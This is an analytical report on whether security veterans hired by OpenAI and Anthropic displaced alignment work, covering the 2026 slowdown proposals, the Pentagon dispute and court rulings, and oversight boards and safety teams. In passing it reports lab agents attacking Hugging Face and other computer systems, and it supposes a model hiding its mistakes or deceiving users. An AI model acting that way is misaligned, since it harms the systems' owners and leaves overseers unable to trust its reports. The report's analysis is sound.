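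Only the race to build stronger models gives a lab a direct reason to cut alignment tests before training one. A lab can spread or sell the models it already has while its researchers study the next one. Competing to spread or sell models could still take engineers and computing power away from alignment work, and customers who depend on a lab's models may press for better ones.

Katrina Mulligan named a different danger. She said that when people ask her about the biggest risk from AI, she always answers "keeping on doing things the same way". She also wanted more testing before anyone relied on models in combat, and suggested starting with military health care. Neither she nor Chhabra raised the danger of a misaligned model, although Mulligan described the document setting out the values OpenAI teaches its models. The panel was about national security, and nobody asked them about misalignment.

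#### Who used the China argument first

The technology industry promoted the idea of an AI race with China for its own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used the idea to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for instance, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

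At Anthropic, the argument came before most of the veterans arrived. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2024 essay by Amodei as expressing a view similar to Aschenbrenner's. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei argued for export controls as a way to keep democracies ahead. Chhabra left the White House that year, so he is very unlikely to have given Amodei either idea as a colleague.

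The timing at OpenAI is more consistent with the veterans' influence. When the company warned the American government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes, Mulligan had been there for about a year and Paul Nakasone for nine months. But Google wrote to the government on the same day about "global AI competition", and no comparable appointment is publicly known at Google DeepMind. Both companies were responding to an administration whose goal was dominance in AI, so they had an obvious reason to use its language.

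The second premise is therefore the weakest. Veterans may have made the China argument more credible or detailed, but the labs did not need them to introduce it.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The number later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who lists Pachocki and Amodei among the signatories.

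The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the rivals' models remain just as dangerous. Competition among American companies is enough to create this problem, even without China or security veterans.

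National security rules had also just delayed some models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These delays affected who could use the models but did not necessarily slow the training of new ones. They still count against the third premise, because officials trained to think about rival states can also see danger in releasing a model too soon.

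#### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further than the letter on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of more capable misaligned agents might do. He proposed outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

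*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei combined the slowdown with tougher measures against China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to block smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. The chip controls would apply to China at once, before the slowdown eventually applied to both countries.

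China's state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, objected that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, who directs AI research at a Shenzhen institute, made an argument resembling securitisation theory. He told the paper that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". China's commerce ministry treated the essay almost as if it were American government policy.

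American critics wanted more evidence for the danger from China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, before its lead became dangerous. Without those answers, a lab can't work out how long it could safely delay.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. He rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues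 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is too optimistic, the delay he is willing to accept may be too short.

#### How the proposals treat China

| Proposal | Pace of development | China |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | No slowdown yet, but tools that would make one possible | The US should support an international effort |
| Amodei, September | Slower progress, perhaps gaining a year or two | Stricter chip controls, and coordination where possible |
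| Parrack, October | Slower progress, which the US can afford | The US should keep its lead in computing power |
| Amodei, November | A speed limit, but no pause | Coordination on safety, with export controls kept in place |
| Lifland, December | A pause in AI research as soon as possible | A negotiated slowdown; if China insists on racing, the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing |

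Lifland wants the longest delay but would still end it to avoid losing to China. People can therefore take the rivalry seriously and still support a slowdown, but the rivalry limits how much delay they will accept, and Amodei's limit is much lower than Lifland's. If veterans made a lab's leaders more afraid of China, they could have crowded out alignment work by lowering that limit, even at a lab that supports a slowdown.

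Rivals can also cooperate on some things. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development at their September talks, although it expected no treaty. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. People who have worked on nuclear security probably know a good deal about such hotlines.

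#### The veterans on pacing

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while the company employed former government officials. That is strong evidence against the claim that hiring such people makes a lab unable to consider delay, but it doesn't show whether they supported him, tried to weaken the proposal or had nothing to do with it.

Chhabra does not appear to have commented publicly on the slowdown. His clearest statement on related policy came in December 2025, when he told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He also criticized the Biden administration, where he had led export control policy, for not acting decisively or quickly enough.

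His testimony fits Amodei's position that the United States should keep chips from China while slowing its own labs, but it fits racing equally well. Anthropic made a similar argument in a May 2026 paper on competition with China, saying that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. A company that believes this can use some of its lead for alignment work or try to extend it.

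James Baker, Anthropic's strategist-in-residence, came closer to the case for pacing when he complained that people were not thinking enough about AI that improves itself, the danger Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down. Baker used to run the Pentagon office that studies long-term competition between states, yet he also worried about a danger from the technology itself.

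## Military contracts and the loyalties of former officials

James Baker's views are hard to predict from his career, but many critics expect former officials to go on serving the agencies they left. Applied to AI labs, their argument is:

1. Officials absorb the priorities of the agencies that employ them.
2. They keep those priorities when they move to a lab.
3. Defense and intelligence agencies want AI with few restrictions on its use.
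4. So a lab that hires former officials becomes less willing to refuse those agencies.

The Pentagon's demand in February 2026 that AI companies drop their limits on military use was an unusually direct test of this argument. Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed an agreement, although both employed former Pentagon or White House officials.

### Reactions to Nakasone and Driscoll

When Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, his admirers and critics both assumed that his years at the NSA showed how he would behave as a director. Senator Mark Warner's praise, reported by Axios, was based on that experience. Edward Snowden called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). Snowden already distrusted the company and had attacked it a year earlier for keeping its training data secret.

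Stavroula Pabst argued more specifically in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of military spending, that OpenAI wanted a share of American military and intelligence contracts. She noted that such contracts with major technology companies from 2019 to 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion. Her own evidence suggests that Nakasone did not start OpenAI's pursuit of military work, since the company had removed its ban on military uses from its website earlier in 2024, before he joined.

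Gwanhoo Lee, a professor, similarly saw OpenAI's hiring of Dan Driscoll in November 2026 as a way to win government business, and called it "a continuation of their trend" (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'*). OpenAI had partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, in late 2024 to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats. Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use AI responsibly.

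Lee's argument requires only that Driscoll know how the Pentagon buys things and whom to call, not that he be loyal to it. His loyalty to its leaders is doubtful anyway. He resigned as Secretary of the Army two months before OpenAI hired him, after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernization. In government, he pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. OpenAI sells such software, so if he keeps arguing for this, outsiders won't be able to tell whether he is acting on an old conviction or in his new employer's interests.

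### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its contract, worth $200 million according to Tom's Hardware, did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

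In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries and the Pentagon's top lawyer to the meeting.

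Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law was not enough protection against mass surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

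He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

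On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

#### The court cases

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts (Anthropic appeal brief, 2026), and the courts disagreed.

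In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

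In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

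Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown that they are hostile (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

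For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. That afternoon, Sam Altman told employees that a deal was emerging. Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, both former Pentagon officials, also spoke. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one of them blamed Amodei for the breakdown with Anthropic because he had offended the department's leaders, partly with blog posts that the department "got upset about".

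That remark is some of the best evidence for the argument that former officials keep their old loyalties. It describes a dispute over surveillance and weapons as a failure to get along with a customer, which is how the customer might describe it. But someone who had never worked at the Pentagon could have said the same thing to reassure nervous colleagues, and it may have been partly true.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) was less absolute.

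| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use allowed, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, with conditions |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if current law permits it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous until models are reliable and proper guardrails exist | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
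| Other decisions | No exception requested | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval |

OpenAI relied more on technical control than on the contract's wording. It kept the right to decide which safeguards to run and would provide its models only through the cloud, arguing that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI staff with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be involved. Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

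Critics quickly noticed that the original contract banned "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information but did not mention data the government buys. Mulligan assured an OpenAI researcher that the contract excluded intelligence work under Title 50, the part of American law that generally covers the CIA and the NSA. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that this "doesn't solve the problem" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). The Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work outside Title 50 and could still use AI to analyze purchased data.

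The Information reported that by Monday 2 March, current and former employees were publicly criticizing the deal and more people were uninstalling ChatGPT. That night, OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly covered purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The amendment closed the gap Jain had identified, at least on paper, but it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover Americans whose messages an agency picks up while watching foreigners. Jain had also warned that the Pentagon could change the policies on which the contract depends. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, but the published text gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

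Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, five days after the amendment. She objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI later clarified that she was responsible for hardware and operations in the robotics division and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). OpenAI therefore did not lose an alignment researcher when she left. Her complaint about haste is more relevant to alignment, because a company that rushes a decision about weapons might also rush one about a misaligned model.

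### Similar backgrounds, different conduct

Anthropic did not accept Hegseth's terms despite having former officials on its staff and advisory council, which suggests that such officials do not reliably make labs obey the Pentagon. Tarun Chhabra had come from the White House, and the council included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting Secretary of Defense. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, had worked for the National Security Council under President Obama. She attended the meeting with Hegseth and later gave the court a sworn declaration disputing the government's account, according to AIChief.

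Nakasone also disagreed with the Pentagon about the designation. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that he told a conference on 2 March, "this is not a supply chain risk", and warned that the country needed both Anthropic and OpenAI to work with the government. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter calling the designation an inappropriate use of executive authority, according to Gizmodo. Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army, called it a dangerous precedent.

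These former officials may have kept the priorities they had in government and still opposed Hegseth, because an agency's priorities change with its leaders. Someone who spent years persuading technology companies to trust the Pentagon could see the designation as an attack on that work. Anyone who argues from former loyalties has to specify whether they mean loyalty to an institution, its traditions or whoever runs it now.

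Nakasone's comments on surveillance fit the argument better. He said that it should comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, whereas Amodei objected that existing law allows too much. Two years after retiring from the NSA, Nakasone also said Americans needed to trust "us", and explained that he meant the agency and the intelligence community. Snowden could fairly cite that remark. But the amended contract barred the NSA, among other agencies, from using OpenAI's services.

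Where the veterans work now predicts their positions better than where they used to work. Heck supported Anthropic's account, and Baker and Mulligan defended OpenAI's deal. Nakasone's view of the designation matched that of OpenAI, which had told the government it opposed the label. This resembles the finding that who executives work with explains their beliefs better than their careers do. The pattern may also exist just because companies rarely send employees out to contradict them, which makes public statements a poor guide to what anyone argued in private.

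#### Other differences between the labs

Two companies are too few to show that background makes no difference, especially when they differ in many other ways. People who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and one of them still runs it. Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A lab that has already made one such sacrifice may find the next one easier.

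Anthropic and OpenAI also had different bargaining positions. Anthropic was defending exceptions in an existing contract, while OpenAI was negotiating a new one after the Pentagon had turned against Anthropic, its main supplier of AI for classified work. The Pentagon may have offered OpenAI conditions it would not give Anthropic, either because it needed a replacement quickly or because it preferred dealing with Altman. OpenAI asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic.

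Anthropic's refusal also doesn't prove that its veterans had no influence. Without them, it might have asked for five exceptions instead of two. OpenAI might have signed the original contract even without Baker and Mulligan, or it might have obtained weaker safeguards because it lacked their knowledge of the department. Mulligan's job covers such agreements, so she probably worked on this one, but neither lab has published a record of who argued for what.

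The comparison rules out only the strongest version of the argument, in which hiring former officials is enough to make a lab comply.

### Limits on military use and alignment work

A critic could object that this comparison does not concern alignment, because a model that helps the Pentagon track Americans is doing what its user wants. A lab that refuses to allow this is deciding which uses are acceptable, and it could do that without any alignment researchers.

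The objection is right about surveillance, but less so about autonomous weapons. Amodei refused them mainly because, he said, current models are not reliable enough, and a weapon can be unreliable because it pursues something its operators did not intend. The joint research he offered might have included alignment work, depending on why the models were failing.

The dispute also shows that alignment is hard to define by what both developers and users intend, since they can want different things. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse a task that the Pentagon considered lawful, the company and the Pentagon might disagree about whether the model was aligned or defective.

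The appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during military operations. Commanders have good reason to fear such shutdowns, but alignment researchers deliberately train models to stop when a task looks wrong, as OpenAI has done since its agents attacked Hugging Face.

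#### Refusing a powerful customer

Suppose a lab supplies a model to the Pentagon, and its researchers later find that the model hides its mistakes on long tasks. The lab might want to withdraw the model or restrict what it does. If the Pentagon depended on the model, it could treat the restriction as a threat to its operations, much as it treated Anthropic's restrictions. Fear of that reaction could keep the lab from acting on what its researchers found, which would make their alignment work less useful.

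The penalty for refusing the Pentagon can be much larger than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and even $2 billion would be ten times the value of its $200 million contract. The company survived and kept its exceptions, so a lab can refuse, but a smaller or less profitable one might not be able to afford to.

OpenAI's right to control its own safeguards could matter more to alignment than the contract's wording on surveillance, because it gives the company a contractual basis for adding a restriction after a bad test result. If Mulligan or Baker helped obtain that right, they helped alignment work. However, OpenAI has not had to use it publicly against the Pentagon's wishes, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that it can punish a supplier by means outside the contract.

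Employees also give a lab some power to refuse. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI changed its contract within days of protests by staff and users. A lab that ignored such protests would risk losing people it can't easily replace.

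#### The attention of senior staff

Military contracts can also crowd out alignment work by taking up leaders' time. The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who has focused on AI safety, tried to calm employees about the deal. Barak is the clearest example, because he could have spent that time on safety research. But the report covers only a few days, and explaining the company's safeguards was a reasonable job for someone who understood them.

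Anthropic's refusal also took time. Within eight days of the first statement, Amodei had published a second, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. The company then spent months in two courts. Refusing the Pentagon may have occupied Anthropic's leaders more than agreeing occupied OpenAI's, and in both cases the work began with Hegseth's demand rather than with any security veteran.

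Classified contracts create a longer-lasting problem. In March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner, who had praised Nakasone's appointment in 2024, and five other senators wrote to OpenAI and five other companies. The senators defended a company's right to set limits on military use and asked how staff with security clearances could warn leaders who lack clearances about misuse, according to *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Warner's office, 2026).

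Classification, like compartmentalization inside a lab, could keep alignment researchers from learning that a model had deceived its users. Former officials who have kept their clearances could be among the few executives allowed to hear the details. They could then press for the model's withdrawal, or at least for permission to tell the alignment team what had happened.

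## Oversight seats, alignment teams and release decisions since 2024

A former official who wants a lab to withdraw a deceptive model is more likely to succeed from an oversight seat than from a policy job. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are both small, so giving a seat to a retired general could keep an alignment researcher out. This tradeoff is sharper than in ordinary hiring, where a lab can employ both a counterintelligence officer and a researcher, because a committee of five can't keep adding members. If security veterans have displaced alignment work, the clearest evidence should be in who holds these seats, what happened to the alignment teams, and which models the labs released.

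### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after the leaders of the company's Superalignment team resigned. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman. Five senior employees also had seats, among them John Schulman, the head of alignment science, and Matt Knight, the head of security. OpenAI retained two former officials as advisers: Rob Joyce, who had run cybersecurity at the NSA, and John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's national security division.

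OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already included a staff member from alignment and another from security when Paul Nakasone joined in June 2024, and OpenAI did not remove anyone to make room for him.

Schulman left OpenAI in August, and the next month the company turned the committee into an independent group of directors, without Altman or any employees. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, became its chair. The committee also gained the power to delay releases. When OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's safety framework allowed it.

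For the next two years, the committee included a former NSA director but no career alignment researcher, although Kolter's work on how attackers can manipulate models is close to alignment research. This is the best evidence of crowding out among the seats at OpenAI. But the change that removed employees from the committee also removed the head of security. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI's board lost three members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in November 2023. That was seven months before Nakasone arrived, so he did not displace them.

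Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, 27 months after Nakasone. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Christiano joined both boards, but he is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

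Christiano is also hard to classify. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on testing models for abilities that affect national security. He will recuse himself from the center's model evaluations and from any of its work involving OpenAI. The foundation cited both his government experience and his alignment research when it appointed him.

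OpenAI could add an alignment researcher without removing the general, so the two were not competing for one seat. It is harder to explain why OpenAI took so long to add one. The directors may have cared less about alignment than about security until the company's own agents started breaking into other people's computers. They may also have struggled to find a qualified person who was free to serve.

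### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial stake control a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove part of the board. Anthropic hoped the trustees would support both alignment and security by giving its leaders reason to test future models for catastrophic risks or protect those models from hostile states, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market".

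The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, though by loops's account it could do so only through the directors it has chosen.

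Nine people have served as trustees.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, former intelligence and White House official | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organizations | 2023 | January 2026 |
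| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department, think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law, California Supreme Court | January 2026 | Still serving |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

#### Who replaced whom

The trust once had an alignment researcher, Christiano, and now has a foreign-policy expert, Fontaine, but Christiano left 14 months before Fontaine arrived. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Christiano was leaving to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

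Fontaine did not take the last available seat either. If the trust still had five seats, at least one was empty from Matheny's departure in December 2023 until the trust added Stubbs in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and two were empty for part of that time. The trustees could have appointed an alignment researcher alongside Fontaine at any point, but they either chose not to or failed to find one.

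The trustees' priorities may have changed. When Fontaine joined, Dario Amodei said the appointment would help with decisions that shape "the global balance of power". Welcoming Cuéllar, Shah similarly described AI as "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" (Anthropic, 2026). The trust then turned to economics with Bernanke, who Anthropic said would contribute to its economic research. The trustees have filled four seats since Christiano left, none with an alignment researcher.

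Existing trustees elect new ones, so Fontaine could vote on the last three appointments, but he was one of three or four voters. The trust's interest in geopolitics was already clear when it appointed him, and he had no vote on that decision.

#### Jason Matheny

Matheny is hard to classify as either a security veteran or an alignment supporter. He ran IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, and worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, so his career makes him as much a security veteran as Fontaine. But he has also worried about catastrophes from AI for many years, and in 2007, before he entered government, he published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He was in charge of RAND when it produced its study of the theft of model weights.

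Matheny left the trust to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. If we classify him by his career, the trust had one security veteran in 2023 and still has one, but it has lost its only alignment specialist. If we classify him by his concerns, the trust began with two people focused on AI catastrophe, one of them from the intelligence world. The crowding-out argument works only if people with intelligence careers usually lack such concerns, and Matheny's example shows that they can have them.

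#### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust's choice of directors matters more than its own membership. The trust can appoint four of the board's seven directors. When it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority.

The trust lost its majority when Jay Kreps, another of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that it had still not filled his seat in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. While the seat was empty, Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems and the company published its second risk report.

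None of the four people it had put on the board was a security veteran or an alignment researcher. The two besides Kreps and Narasimhan were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former corporate finance chief and White House deputy chief of staff. Business experience seems to have mattered more than either specialty.

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a stock market listing, the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The founders will therefore probably have more influence over Anthropic's alignment work than any trustee, whatever the trustee's background.

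### OpenAI's safety teams

At OpenAI, the safety teams have changed much more than the committee. The table below lists those changes alongside the arrival of the security veterans.

| Date | Safety teams and staff | Security veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Researchers on AGI safety are leaving | Katrina Mulligan joins |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team ends | |
| June 2024 | | Paul Nakasone joins the board |
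| August 2024 | About 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remain | |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team ends | |
| August 2025 | | Aristedes Mahairas starts |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team ends | |
| April 2026 | | Sasha Baker is in post |
| July 2026 | Preparedness team reportedly ends; OpenAI denies it | |
| November 2026 | | Caroline Zier is in post; Dan Driscoll joins |

The heaviest known losses came first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August, a fall of nearly half in a few months. The decline began just after Mulligan joined, and Nakasone arrived partway through it. These figures are a former employee's estimate, and some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects.

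#### The reasons people gave

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. In the same posts, Leike listed security among the subjects that deserved more of OpenAI's attention. He evidently saw security and alignment as both losing out to products, which is nearly the opposite of the crowding-out thesis.

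Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company became more commercial. Goldman mentions new finance and product chiefs, not former officials, as signs of that shift. Kokotajlo also complained about the influence of communications and lobbying staff. He may have been referring in part to colleagues of Mulligan, who worked on policy, but he did not name her or mention national security.

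Schulman, by contrast, said he was leaving for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, not because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI then reassigned the members of his team.

None of these people publicly blamed a security veteran. Departing employees may hold back to protect friendships or avoid legal trouble, but Leike and Kokotajlo openly criticized the company's leaders and could have criticized its security veterans too.

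#### The two teams that ended in 2026

Despite its name, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team worked mainly on explaining the company's mission to employees and the public. It had six or seven people. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up the team, moved its members to other teams and made its leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. Because of the kind of work the team did, its end is weak evidence about research into models' aims.

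The Preparedness team was more important because it assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed safeguards. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

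Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, but they dispute whether those leaders still make up a team. The danger is that no one below Jain will be clearly responsible for a risk that spans more than one area, such as a misaligned model with strong hacking skills.

If OpenAI did end the Preparedness team, it is hard to blame the veterans. The team worked largely on cyberattacks and biological weapons, the subjects that former officials care about most. A general who wanted to move resources from misalignment to misuse would be unlikely to start by breaking up the main team that studied misuse. According to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

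### Anthropic's alignment staff

Anthropic has not published a comparable headcount for alignment. The closest available figures are for its counterintelligence hires, which have risen every year since 2024. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made those hires in addition to hiring new alignment researchers or instead of hiring them.

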